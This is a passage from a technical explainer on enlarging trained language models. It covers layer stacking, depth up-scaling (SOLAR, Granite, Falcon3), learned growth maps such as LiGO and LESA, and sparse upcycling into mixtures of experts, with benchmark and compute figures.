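LLaMA Pro kept its general knowledge and gained much of CodeLLaMA's programming ability. But the two models also differ in the amount and type of training data, so the table cannot show how much the frozen layers helped.

A smaller experiment on legal text is a fairer test because it compares several methods on the same material. With eight new blocks, the model scored 75.1 on a task about unfair contract terms, against 70.6 for ordinary fine-tuning. Its average on five general benchmarks was also slightly higher, at 56.7 against 55.0. But it scored only 41.7 on MMLU, close to the fine-tuned model's 41.1 and well below the 46.9 of Llama 2 7B in the main results. Freezing a layer's weights evidently doesn't guarantee that the layer keeps working as before, since the new blocks change the vectors it receives.

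The legal experiment also varied the number and position of the new blocks. Increasing the number from one to eight raised the score from 67.5 to 75.1, but using 16 or 32 brought no real further gain. Placing eight blocks together at the top of the model gave a score of 61.0. Placing them at the bottom gave 0.8, and the model's general abilities also collapsed. If all the new blocks start as identities, these versions compute the same function before training, so the differences arise during training. Wu and colleagues suspect that changes at the bottom cause errors that spread through every later layer.

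### Stacking copies

In *Efficient Training of BERT by Progressively Stacking*, Gong, He and colleagues (2019) compared identity layers with copies and found that copies worked better. They had noticed that attention heads in BERT's upper layers often behave like heads in the lower layers. Many attend to neighbouring words and to the marker at the start of the text. They reasoned that a trained shallow model could therefore serve as both the lower and the upper half of a deeper one.

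"Efficient Training of BERT by Progressively Stacking" trained a 3-layer BERT for 50,000 steps, stacked two copies of it, trained the resulting 6-layer model for 70,000 steps, stacked again, and trained the 12-layer model for the remaining 280,000. Each stacking kept the learning rate but reset the optimizer state. The early steps take less compute because the model has fewer layers. Counting each layer at each step as one unit, the schedule uses 3.93 million units, 18% fewer than the 4.8 million for a model with 12 layers throughout. The stacked model reached the ordinary model's loss in 338 hours instead of 441, and scored 78.4 against 77.4 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

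The versions with identity layers learned slowly and saved no time. Their new layers had zero output matrices but random weights elsewhere, and the attention heads in those layers did not develop useful patterns. LLaMA Pro's identity blocks start with copied attention weights, which may be why they did well, although Wu and colleagues also had a different goal. *Stacking Your Transformers*, a systematic comparison of growth operators, later favoured stacking for language models too.

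Gong and colleagues found that if they trained the shallow model beyond a certain point before stacking, the whole process was no faster than training the deep model from scratch. A shallow model's loss eventually levels off above the loss a deep model can reach, so further steps on it are wasted. The waste matters less to a company that wants to release the small model anyway.

### Depth up-scaling

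Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *SOLAR 10.7B*, applied stacking to a finished model and introduced the term depth up-scaling. The parent was Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. They made two copies, removed the last 8 layers from the first and the first 8 from the second, and joined what was left:

first copy: layers 1 to 24

second copy: layers 9 to 32

total: 2 × (32 − 8) = 48

Layers 9 to 24 appear twice, while the first 8 and last 8 appear once. Kim and colleagues chose 48 layers to fit their hardware.

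Doubling the model would place layer 1 directly after layer 32, so a layer trained on raw token embeddings would receive vectors that were nearly ready for predicting the next word. Dropping layers makes the jump smaller, from layer 24 back to layer 9. The model still did worse than Mistral 7B immediately after the join, but it recovered quickly with further training. Kim and colleagues credit the smaller jump for the recovery, but they did not compare different numbers of dropped layers.

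After further training, SOLAR averaged 66.0 on six benchmarks, against 61.0 for Mistral 7B. More than half of that gain came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, where the score rose from 37.8 to 55.5. On MMLU it rose only from 64.2 to 65.5. The paper does not compare SOLAR with a 32-layer Mistral trained further on the same data, so the contribution of the 16 extra layers is hard to judge. Its description of the further training gives no token count, and Wu and colleagues note that Mistral 7B's paper gives none either, so neither part of SOLAR's cumulative compute is known.

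*XMainframe* (2024), on a model for maintaining old mainframe software, uses the same formula with different numbers. It starts from two copies of the 30-layer DeepSeek-Coder 7B and drops 6 layers from each, which again gives 2 × (30 − 6) = 48 layers. Two of the baselines in *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) enlarge Llama 3.1 8B by established methods. One joins the bottom 24 layers to the top 24, as in SOLAR, and the other adds an identity block after every second layer, as in LLaMA Pro. Both produce 48 layers and 11.5 billion parameters, so you cannot tell from a model's shape how its developer enlarged it or how many layers its parent had.

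### Granite, Falcon and other releases

IBM's Granite 34B Code is a larger and better documented case. *Granite Code Models* (Mishra, Stallone and colleagues, 2024) describes how IBM built it from two copies of a 20-billion-parameter model with 52 layers. IBM removed the last 8 layers of the first copy and the first 8 of the second, then joined the copies to make a model with 2 × (52 − 8) = 88 layers.

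The parent was a checkpoint from the 20-billion-parameter run, saved after 1.6 trillion tokens. IBM trained the enlarged model on another 1.4 trillion tokens of code and then on 500 billion tokens of mixed code and text. The 20B run continued to 3 trillion tokens and then had its own 500 billion tokens of mixed data. The released 20B model is therefore a sibling of the 34B model, and the 34B model's history should include only the first 1.6 trillion tokens of the 20B run. By the 6ND rule, those tokens took about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, and the enlarged model's own training took about 3.9 × 10²³. The parent's training accounts for a third of the cumulative compute. Training all 88 layers on the full 3.5 trillion tokens would have taken about 7.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so growing the model saved roughly 19% of the compute.

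The proportions are very different for Falcon3-10B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in December 2024. According to Hugging Face's *Falcon3* (2024) documentation, the developers trained the 7B model on 14 trillion tokens, duplicated its "redundant layers" and trained the result on 2 trillion more. The documentation does not specify which layers they duplicated. The institute's model card, *Falcon3-10B-Base* (2024), lists 40 layers for the child and 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips for the extra training. By the 6ND rule, the parent's training took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the child's own run took about 1.2 × 10²³, about a sixth of the cumulative compute.

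Methods differ in where they add new layers and how they initialize them. *Babel* (2025), on a family of multilingual models, adds them in the second half of the network because earlier research found the middle and later layers less sensitive to editing. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) adds them in the first half, arguing that early layers matter more for learning new facts. It initializes each new layer as the average of two neighbours and reports better results than with LLaMA Pro's identity copies. The LESA method (2025) predicts a new layer's weights from the layers around it.

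*Babel*'s developers tried copied layers, copied layers with added noise, and layers of zeros, and chose mainly by how well the enlarged model performed before further training. This test takes little compute, but it is a doubtful guide to how well the model will learn. In *bert2BERT*, the widening method with the higher starting loss saved more compute, and Gong and colleagues found that identity layers learned more slowly than copied layers, even though adding them causes no initial loss of quality.

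### Why copied layers work at all

The residual connection explains part of it. A layer turns x into x + f(x). If an identical copy follows, the vector becomes

x + f(x) + f(x + f(x))

When f(x) is small compared with x, the copy receives nearly the same vector as the original and adds nearly the same thing, so the result is close to x + 2f(x). The copy moves the vector further in roughly the same direction, and the next layer can usually still use it. Without the residual connection, the copy would receive only f(x), which could be unlike anything it had processed in training.

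The same reasoning applies to SOLAR's larger jump. When layer 9 receives the output of layer 24, the vector still contains the original embedding and everything that layers 1 to 8 added. It also contains the outputs of 16 more layers, which layer 9 had never received as input before. That would explain why quality drops.

Neighbouring layers are also partly interchangeable. *SHARP* (2025) reports that replacing one layer's feed-forward block in Llama 2 7B with the block from the layer next to it barely raises perplexity, a measure of prediction error calculated from the loss, for most layers. The exceptions are the first and last layers, which SOLAR's recipe leaves in place.

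Kim and colleagues' explanation does not predict how the size of the drop varies. Granite's join goes from layer 44 back to layer 9, a jump of 35 layers, compared with 15 in SOLAR. Yet Mishra and colleagues saw only a small drop and remarked on the contrast with SOLAR. Granite's parent has more layers, so each one may change the vector less, but the jump is larger even as a fraction of the parent's depth. Neither team gives figures when describing the drop, so it is hard to compare the two cases further.

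Which layers are copied may matter more than the distance between them. The Korean company KT enlarged an 8-billion-parameter model by copying layers with high cosine similarity scores, assuming that these layers preserve the information they receive. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that the enlarged model scored about the same as its parent before any further training. This fits the formula above, since adding f(x) twice does little harm if f(x) is small. However, a copy that changes its input only slightly may also contribute little until it has learned something new.

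### Merges with no further training

Hobbyists have been stacking layers without any training. Mergekit, a free command-line tool, builds a model from a short recipe that lists the source models and the layers to take from each. *LLMTailor* (2026) points out that it copies only the weights, not the optimizer state. Kim and colleagues mention that a community model made from Mistral 7B used the same arrangement as SOLAR at about the same time. People call such models frankenmerges, particularly when the layers come from different models. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) says that most followed a similar recipe with little experimentation.

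David Noel Ng describes a more systematic search in *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026). In mid-2024 he duplicated seven middle layers of a 72-billion-parameter model based on Qwen2, without changing any weights, and the result took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard. The model card for *RYS XLarge* lists an average improvement of 2.61%. The score on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, rose by 17.72%, while instruction following fell by 2.05%. These percentages appear to be relative to the parent's scores, since the six individual changes average almost 5%, not 2.61%.

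Someone else had fine-tuned the model's parent from Qwen2-72B, and later fine-tuned the enlarged version to produce a 78-billion-parameter model that took over first place. Duplicating layers added no training compute, so multiplying the larger parameter count by the parent's training tokens would overstate the compute behind the merge by about 8%.

Ng later repeated the search on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers, scoring each possible repeated block on short tests of mental arithmetic and emotional understanding. Repeating blocks in the middle often helped, while repeating layers near either end hurt performance. On larger tests of 120 arithmetic questions and 139 social scenarios, repeating a single layer once raised the emotional score by 0.095 from the original model's score of about 0.74. Repeating eight layers raised it only slightly more, by 0.101. The arithmetic gains amounted to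 only two or three questions and could easily be chance. Ng also used these same tests to pick the best of 397 candidates, so the reported gains probably overstate the real improvement.

Other work supports the general pattern. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) runs a few layers of a finished model more than once, with a correction to keep the vectors stable. The best layers to repeat were about 40–60% of the way through the network, and two Gemma models improved on most reasoning benchmarks. In *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025) found instead that duplicating the first layers once or twice often helped. They duplicated only the attention blocks, while Ng repeated whole layers, which may explain the difference.

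These experiments help explain why a model can recover so quickly after depth up-scaling. Some middle layers can already be useful when run a second time, before training has adapted them to it. The experiments also complicate any comparison between a grown model and its parent, because part of any improvement may come from the extra computation on each token rather than from further training.

### What the added layers end up doing

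In ordinary transformers, the later layers often contribute little, a problem known as the curse of depth. Researchers can skip many layers in the second half without losing much accuracy. Adding layers could make the problem worse, but there is evidence that models grown in a certain way use their depth more fully and do better at reasoning.

Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, grew models in stages during a single pretraining run. An existing method, gradual stacking, adds a copy of the last few layers at each stage. Their method, MIDAS, copies a block from the middle instead, because the last layers have a specialized role that a copy would disrupt.

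Their smallest model grew from 4 layers to 24 in six stages. In the main schedule, the number of steps in stage i is proportional to i², so most of the training happens at or near full depth. The cost relative to training all 24 layers throughout is

Σ i² × (i/6) / Σ i² = 441 / (6 × 91) ≈ 0.81

This is a 19% saving, or a 1.24-fold speedup in the paper's terms. The grown and ordinary models trained on the same data in the same order. Closed-book questions in the table test memorized facts, and open-book questions come with a passage containing the answer. A calculator did the arithmetic for the maths problems.

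| Model | Loss | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, ordinary | 1.996 | 13.2 | 33.3 | 23.5 |
| 1B, MIDAS | 2.009 | 11.7 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| 2B, ordinary | 1.926 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| 2B, MIDAS | 1.929 | 15.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| 8B, ordinary | 1.841 | 21.1 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| 8B, MIDAS | 1.844 | 21.8 | 40.0 | 43.1 |

The grown models predicted text slightly less well but solved more maths problems at every size. Their advantage on open-book questions shrank to almost nothing at 8 billion parameters. The maths advantage remained after fine-tuning on GSM8K, with the grown 2B model scoring 10.4% and the comparison model 5.3%. The grown models also did better on simple artificial tasks, such as finding the value of a variable in a list of assignments.

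The effect depends on which layers are copied. With the same schedule, the 1B model that copied its last layers scored 17.3 on maths problems and 31.6 on open-book questions, both lower than the ordinary model's scores. The evidence for better reasoning therefore covers stacking in the middle, but not every form of stacking.

Saunshi and colleagues suggest that growth makes a model resemble a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times. Blocks that began as copies still had similar weights at the end of training. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) adds support by showing that looped models also tend to reason better than their loss would suggest, though it does not establish why. Copied blocks are less constrained than a loop because each can specialize. In *One Model, Two Paths*, Shen, Zhao and Li (2026) trained a pretrained model to repeat its middle layers using the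 same weights. Its single-pass predictions became worse unless they trained it for single-pass and repeated use together.

In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary training with MIDAS and LIDAS, their own variant of MIDAS, which centres the copied block on the exact middle layer. They used models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. To see how much each layer contributed, they trained a small adapter that turned that layer's output into a prediction, as if the model ended there. On one variable-assignment task, the ordinary 1.7B model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18 of 24. The grown models kept improving until the last layer, and skipping their late layers did more damage than skipping those of the ordinary model.

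The grown models had also developed repeating units. They grew four layers at a time, and within each four-layer group in the middle of the network, the attention blocks contributed least in the first layer and most in the fourth. Swapping two whole groups did fairly little harm, but reversing four consecutive layers did much more. An ordinary model tolerated reversals among its later layers but quickly lost accuracy when larger groups were swapped. The grown models seem to have learned a short procedure that they repeat with variations.

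It is less certain whether this explains the better reasoning. The 1.7B LIDAS model scored 18.6 on maths problems, against 13.8 for the ordinary model, but further training on mathematical text narrowed the gap, with scores of 24.6 and 23.3. On the artificial reasoning tasks, a model with a different normalization rule scored 44.4, above both the ordinary model's 34.8 and MIDAS's 40.9. That model used its later layers even less than the ordinary one did, so using more of the network's depth is evidently not the only way to improve on these tasks.

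The findings may not apply to models such as SOLAR and Falcon3-10B. The models in these studies started with only a few layers, grew several times, and could develop their repeating structure from the beginning. The parents of SOLAR and Falcon3-10B had finished training, and each layer already had a settled role, before their developers copied any layers. Hugging Face presents the up-scaling of Falcon3-10B as a way to improve reasoning, but the model also trained on 2 trillion more tokens of high-quality data, and its documentation does not separate the two effects.

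## Learning the map from small weights to large ones

Most of the growth rules covered so far do the same kind of arithmetic: each of the child's weights is a weighted sum of the parent's weights. If we list all the parent's weights in one long column, vec(W_small), and all the child's in another, vec(W_large), the whole rule becomes a single matrix M:

vec(W_large) = M × vec(W_small)

With copying, splitting and stacking, the developer fixes the entries of M in advance. Several research groups have instead tried training these entries, hoping to find better starting weights than a hand-written rule gives.

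### One matrix for different rules

The network with two hidden neurons from the section on width is small enough to write out in full. Suppose it has one input, equal to 1, and incoming weights of 3 and 5, so the hidden values are 3 and 5 as before. Its outgoing weights are 2 and −1. Net2WiderNet copies the first neuron and halves its outgoing weight, which turns the four weights (3, 5, 2, −1) into six: (3, 5, 3, 1, −1, 1). M therefore has six rows and four columns:

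| Child weight | × 3 | × 5 | × 2 | × −1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming, neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Incoming, neuron 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Incoming, copy of neuron 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Outgoing, neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| Outgoing, neuron 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Outgoing, copy of neuron 1 | 0 | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 |

Copying a weight repeats a row of M, and splitting one produces entries of ½. If a parent has two layers with one weight each, w₁ and w₂, stacking them gives a child with the weights (w₁, w₂, w₁, w₂). The rows of M are then (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the middle two rows gives (w₁, w₁, w₂, w₂), which repeats each layer in place. A row of (½, ½) averages the two layers, and a row of zeros produces a zero weight, like those in the output matrices of LLaMA Pro's new blocks.

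Some rules need an extra term in the formula for values that don't come from the parent, such as random noise or the identity matrix in Net2DeeperNet. New kinds of component need one too. *MIDUS* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2025) deepens Llama models with memory layers, which look up stored values instead of running a copied feed-forward block, and the parent has no weights that could supply the lookup keys.

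### How LiGO learns the matrix

A full M has one entry for every pair of a parent weight and a child weight. By the formula 12 × L × d², BERT-Small (6 layers, width 512) has about 19 million weights and BERT-Base (12 layers, width 768) has about 85 million. A full M from BERT-Small to BERT-Base would therefore have 1.6 × 10¹⁵ entries, or 19 million for each BERT-Base weight.

*Learning to Grow Pretrained Models for Efficient Transformer Training* makes the problem manageable by restricting M to a width step followed by a depth step. This form is called LiGO, short for linear growth operator.

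The width step turns each 512 × 512 matrix W into B × W × Aᵀ, where A and B are both 768 × 512. B forms new rows by mixing the old rows, and A does the same for columns. The corresponding block of M is then the Kronecker product of A and B, which consists of every product of an entry of A and an entry of B. Without this structure, the block would have about 1.5 × 10¹¹ independent entries, whereas A and B together have fewer than 800,000.

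The depth step then blends the widened layers:

new layer i = Σ_j w_ij × widened layer j

For BERT-Base, w has 12 rows and 6 columns. With stacking, each row would contain a single 1 and five 0s. LiGO allows any values, so a new layer can combine all six old ones. Each type of matrix has its own w, so new query matrices come only from old query matrices.

As with fixed rules, everything that reads from or writes to the running vector has to use the same width mapping. LiGO therefore shares one matrix for this purpose across the model. With the sharing in the paper's algorithm, about 8 million numbers remain to be learned, of which only 576 control depth. The procedure is short:

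1. Calculate a full set of child weights from M and the parent's weights.
2. Run the child on a batch of ordinary training data and calculate its loss.
3. Adjust the entries of M to reduce the loss, leaving the parent's weights unchanged.
4. After 100 such steps, calculate the child's weights once more and train them directly, as in any other run.

For BERT-Base, learning the map M took 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly 0.05% of the compute for training the model from scratch. Training M for 10,000 steps instead of 100 made the larger model converge only slightly sooner, after 214,000 steps instead of 215,000, and the extra compute reduced the overall saving from 44.7% to 38.9%.

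The savings below are relative to training the same child from random weights. They account for the compute used to learn M but not to train the parent.

| Parent and child | Compute saved |
|---|---|
| BERT-Small to BERT-Base | 44.7% |
| BERT-Small to BERT-Large | 30.3% |
| BERT-Base to BERT-Large | 45.2% |
| RoBERTa-Small to RoBERTa-Base | 47.2% |
| GPT-2, 117 million to 345 million parameters | 22.5% |
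| GPT-2, 345 million to 1.5 billion parameters | about 39% |
| DeiT-S to DeiT-B (images) | 55.4% |
| CaiT-XS to CaiT-S (images) | 52.6% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter result is preliminary, from a run of only 15,000 steps.

Growing BERT-Base from a less thoroughly trained parent still gives much of the saving. A BERT-Small trained for 50,000 steps instead of 220,000 saved 35.2%. If the parent used the same batch size as the child, the longer parent run took about 12% of the compute needed to train BERT-Base from scratch, and the shorter one about 3%. Subtracting the parent's compute leaves a saving of about 32% in both cases.

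LiGO also produces a usable model before the child's own training begins. DeiT-B classified 72% of ImageNet images correctly at that point, compared with 81.7% after training. A BERT-Base fine-tuned straight after the 100 steps averaged 81.0 on GLUE tasks, compared with 80.4 for BERT-Small and 82.6 for the fully trained LiGO model.

### Predicting a layer from its neighbours

LiGO needs training data because it fits M by reducing the child's loss. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) use only the parent's weights in *LESA*. They reasoned that if layers change gradually through a network, a layer should be predictable from the ones on either side.

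The method handles one type of matrix at a time. For the query matrices of Llama 3 8B, for example, it places the matrices from all 32 layers side by side and applies singular value decomposition. This expresses every layer's matrix as a combination of the same basis vectors, with a table of coefficients V_i for layer i. A small neural network then learns to predict V_i from V_(i−1) and V_(i+1). A 32-layer model supplies 30 training examples, and training takes less than five minutes, not counting the decomposition.

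The training loss needs a second term that keeps the predicted matrices at a normal size. Without it, most of them shrank to between a tenth and a sixth of the originals' size.

To grow the model, Yang and colleagues give the predictor two adjacent layers, such as 20 and 21, and insert the layer it predicts between them. This differs slightly from the training task, where the two inputs were always two layers apart, and no real layer exists between 20 and 21 to compare the prediction with. The evidence for gradual change is also limited, because their plots showed clear continuity for only one of the feed-forward matrices. Because the predictor is nonlinear, LESA does not fit the formula with a fixed M.

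The LESA paper added 16 layers to the upper half of Llama 3 8B and compared the result with two copying methods, with all three models at 48 layers. Before further training, perplexity was 6.35 with LESA and 7.81 with SOLAR's arrangement, up from 5.20 in the parent. The table gives the results after 6,000 steps of training on new Wikipedia text.

| Method | Perplexity | Average of 11 benchmarks | MMLU | Training time |
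|---|---|---|---|---|
| LESA | 5.13 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 45.6 hours |
| LLaMA Pro | 5.44 | 62.7 | 64.3 | 56.4 hours |
| SOLAR | 8.09 | 47.9 | 43.7 | 75.6 hours |

The large gap between LESA and SOLAR comes from differences in which layers were trained, as well as from better starting weights. Yang and colleagues trained all of SOLAR's layers but only the new layers of the other two models. When they trained every layer of the LESA model, its loss also fluctuated and fell more slowly.

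LLaMA Pro is a fairer comparison. Its new blocks should start as identities, so the enlarged model should begin at the parent's perplexity of 5.20, better than LESA's 6.35. Yet Yang and colleagues report that LESA started with the lower loss, and their LLaMA Pro model still had a perplexity of 6.06 after 3,000 steps. Their LLaMA Pro baseline may not have started from true identity blocks.

LESA's shorter training time probably comes more from where the new layers are than from how it predicts them. With all the new layers in the upper half, the backward pass can stop halfway down the network. If LLaMA Pro's blocks were spread evenly, this difference alone would make its training about 14% slower than LESA's, compared with the measured 24%. Position also affects quality, as inserting LESA's layers near the input raised the initial perplexity to 57.

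*Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* also builds each new layer from its two neighbours, but without training a predictor. Neuron 7 in one layer usually has a different role from neuron 7 in the next, so averaging the two layers' matrices directly mixes unrelated neurons. The method first matches neurons with similar weights, then averages the matched pairs and sets the new layer's output matrices to zero, as in LLaMA Pro. In the paper's tests on Llama models, it did better overall than LESA, SOLAR and LLaMA Pro, which suggests that a developer can use information from neighbouring layers without learning a map.

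### When learning beats a fixed rule

The LiGO paper reports that LiGO saved 44.7% on BERT-Base, compared with 34.1% for stacking and 29.0% for bert2BERT, which both use fixed rules. Later comparisons are less favourable to LiGO.

Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Pretrained Models by Multi-linear Operators for Efficient Training*, developed a more general learned operator called Mango. It can build a new query matrix from any of the parent's matrices, including those in the feed-forward blocks. To keep the number of entries small, it represents the map as four linked arrays, which handle the type of matrix, its rows, its columns and the layer. They trained both learned operators for 100 steps and measured the compute saved:

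| Child | Mango | LiGO | bert2BERT (fixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-B | 76.4% | 55.7% | 64.4% |
| BERT-Base | 39.2% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| GPT-Base | 59.9% | 38.1% | 43.2% |

Mango did best, but bert2BERT's fixed rule beat LiGO every time. The LiGO paper tested the same pair of DeiT models and found almost the same saving for LiGO, 55.4%, but only 40.8% for bert2BERT. So the two papers disagree mainly about how well the fixed rule works. A learned operator can look much better or worse depending on how carefully the researchers set up the method it is compared with.

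For larger language models, the best evidence comes from *Stacking Your Transformers*, which tested its own implementation of LiGO. The researchers trained models with about 400 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, enlarged them to 1.1 billion parameters and trained them on another 97.5 billion tokens. Counting the parent's compute, the learned map and stacking each saved about 33% over training from scratch when used to add layers. When used to widen the model, the learned map needed about 18% more compute than training from scratch, while copying needed about 1% more.

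One likely reason is that LiGO and Mango choose the map that gives the child the lowest loss at the start. That loss is a doubtful guide to later learning, even for methods with fixed rules. Mallik and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Karp and others in which the loss after a short period of training predicted the ranking of growth operators better than the loss at initialization. Pan and colleagues' results with Mango also suggest this. In one test, making Mango's arrays larger improved the new model's accuracy by 1.19 percentage points, but later training was no faster. The smallest version, which they used for their main results, has about a twelfth as many entries as LiGO by their formulas.

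Developers can also choose a map without training one. *Preservation Is Not Enough for Width Growth* (2026) studies how to choose among several ready-made widened models when compute allows only a short trial of each. *Breaking the Scale Barrier* (2026) converts the weights into frequencies, much as image compression does, pads the high frequencies with zeros and converts them back. This takes milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and developers can optionally refine the weights with training first. *CLIP-Map* (2026) applies a learned map in reverse to shrink CLIP, a model that links images and text.

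Learned methods can also fail badly. On a small mixture-of-experts model, LESA raised perplexity from 7.7 to 1,923, while SOLAR's copying raised it to 76.5. Yang and colleagues had no way to predict the new routers, so they copied them from the previous layer. They think the copied routers did not match the predicted experts.

A learned map seems most useful when the developer can do only a little training after growth and so depends heavily on the child's starting quality. For a long pretraining run, stacking is simpler and, in the largest direct comparison here, just as good. Mango is the main counterexample, but its results come from models of roughly 100 million parameters.

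### Reproducing the starting weights

Developers still grow recent large models with rules that can be stated in one sentence. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) describes training a 14-layer version of the large language model on tens of billions of tokens, then stacking copies of it. *UpLoop* (2026) grows a model by stacking two copies of all its layers and later repeating the middle half three times. It also copies Adam's running averages along with the weights. Anyone with the parent checkpoint can follow such a rule and get exactly the same starting weights, though they also need the random seed if the rule includes random choices.

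The weights of a child model grown with LiGO depend on the training batches used to learn the map, their order, the optimizer settings and the number of steps. Reproducing the child therefore requires a record of these details as well as the method's name. For BERT-Base, the 100 steps used to learn the map processed about 3.3 million tokens, which influenced the child's weights before its own training log began.

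LESA uses no text, but its settings matter just as much. The enlarged Llama model had a perplexity of 6.35 with a learning rate of 0.001 and five passes through the 30 examples, but over 39,000 with a learning rate of 0.0001 and ten passes. Recovering the child's exact starting weights would require the full training recipe, the learned map or a copy of the child saved before its first training step.

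## Turning a dense model into a mixture of experts

Widening or deepening a dense model adds computation for every token, but turning it into a mixture of experts can add little or none. The usual method, sparse upcycling, makes many copies of the parent's feed-forward blocks. As with copied neurons, the copies must become different before the extra parameters are useful.

### Experts and the router

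In a layer with E experts, the router is a small matrix that turns a token's vector x into one score per expert. The layer runs only the K experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs:

output = Σ w_e × f_e(x), summed over the K selected experts

Here f_e is expert e, and w_e is its routing weight, computed by applying softmax to the scores. Attention, normalization and the embeddings work as in a dense model. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token.

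Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, give formulas for the total and active parameters:

total parameters = P_always + E × P_expert

active parameters = P_always + K × P_expert

P_always counts the parameters that every token uses, and P_expert is the size of one expert.

For example, a dense model with 24 layers, a width d of 2,048 and Llama-style feed-forward blocks (three d × 4d matrices each) has 4 × 24 × 2,048² ≈ 0.4 billion parameters in attention and 1.2 billion in the feed-forward blocks, excluding embeddings. The table shows the effect of replacing every feed-forward block with a set of full-size experts.

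| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP per training token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense parent | 1.6 billion | 1.6 billion | 9.7 billion |
| 8 experts, 1 selected | 10.1 billion | 1.6 billion | 9.7 billion |
| 8 experts, 2 selected | 10.1 billion | 2.8 billion | 16.9 billion |
| 32 experts, 1 selected | 39.1 billion | 1.6 billion | 9.7 billion |

With 8 experts, the model has more than six times as many parameters as its parent. It uses the same compute per token as its parent if each router selects one expert, and 75% more if each selects two. The routers add well under 2 million parameters.

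Developers have been building mixture-of-experts models that use a smaller share of their parameters on each token. Mixtral 8x7B, released in 2023, uses about 28%. Kimi K3, from 2026, uses 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4%.

### Copying the feed-forward blocks

Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Upcycling*, introduced the standard recipe. For language models, it has these steps:

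1. Take a trained dense checkpoint and choose which layers to convert. They converted every second layer.
2. Replace the feed-forward block in each chosen layer with 32 experts, all exact copies of that block.
3. Put a new router with small random weights in front of the experts.
4. Copy everything else unchanged, including attention, normalization, the embeddings and the other feed-forward blocks.
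5. Continue training with the parent's batch size and learning rate schedule.

"Sparse Upcycling" converted, or "upcycled", three sizes of T5, a Google language model, into mixtures of experts. The models grew from 248 million to 2.0 billion parameters, from 783 million to 7.2 billion, and from 2.85 billion to 26.3 billion. The paper compared upcycling with training the dense parent for longer. After about 50% more training, the upcycled versions of the two smaller models scored 1.5 to 2 points higher than their dense parents on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. For one image model, a gain of one percentage point took 13% extra training time with upcycling and 58% without it.

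The small T5 model was also deepened by copying enough of its layers to roughly match the mixture's running time. The deeper model soon improved on its parent but did worse than the mixture.

### Keeping the parent's output

While all the experts are still copies of the parent's block f, the layer's output is f(x) multiplied by the sum of the routing weights, so it matches the parent's only if that sum is 1. In an example from Komatsuzaki and colleagues, three selected experts have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so the output is only 60% of the parent's. Dividing each weight by their sum, 0.6, gives 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, which restores the parent's output.

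Whether the block's output shrinks at the start depends on the order in which the router applies softmax and selects experts. If the router first picks the top K experts and then applies softmax to their scores alone, their weights always sum to 1. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, point out that the starting loss then equals the parent's, whichever experts the router selects. If the router instead applies softmax to all E experts first, the selected experts' weights sum to less than 1. With eight equal scores and two selected experts, the block would produce a quarter of its former output.

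With some routers, each expert chooses a fixed number of tokens, rather than each token choosing its experts. A token that no expert chooses gets nothing from the layer's experts, and rescaling the weights cannot fix that. Komatsuzaki and colleagues used this routing for images and for T5's encoder.

Preserving the dense model's output mattered little for language. Normalizing the weights helped the image models, but T5's accuracy in predicting hidden text was 70.7% with normalization and 70.8% without it, and its SuperGLUE score was half a point lower with normalization. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (He, Khattar and colleagues, 2024) even reports that applying softmax before selecting experts works better.

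### Why the experts stay alike

Copied experts have an advantage over copied neurons in a dense layer because the router sends the experts different tokens, which makes their gradients differ from the first step. *Marco-MoE* (2026), a paper on a family of multilingual models, attributes slow specialization to identical experts having identical initial gradients, but their gradients are identical only if they process the same tokens with the same weights.

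When all experts compute the same function and the router's mixing weights sum to 1, changing those weights does not change the output. The prediction loss therefore gives the router no gradient, and it cannot learn which expert suits which token until the experts compute different functions.

Training usually adds a second loss term, the load-balancing loss, which rises when the router sends most tokens to a few experts. To compute it, the share of tokens sent to each expert is multiplied by that expert's average routing probability, and the products are summed over all experts. *OLMoE* (2024), a paper on an open mixture-of-experts model, reports that without this term, one layer at first sent every token to a single expert, and most of the others remained unused.

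Nakamura, Akiba and colleagues (2025), in *Drop-Upcycling*, found a similar collapse in a model upcycled by plain copying. When they balanced the load only across the whole model, two experts in each layer processed nearly all the tokens. Balancing each layer separately spread the tokens more evenly but hardly changed the loss or the benchmark scores, possibly because the experts were still close to copies and it made little difference which of them processed a token.

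### Making the experts different

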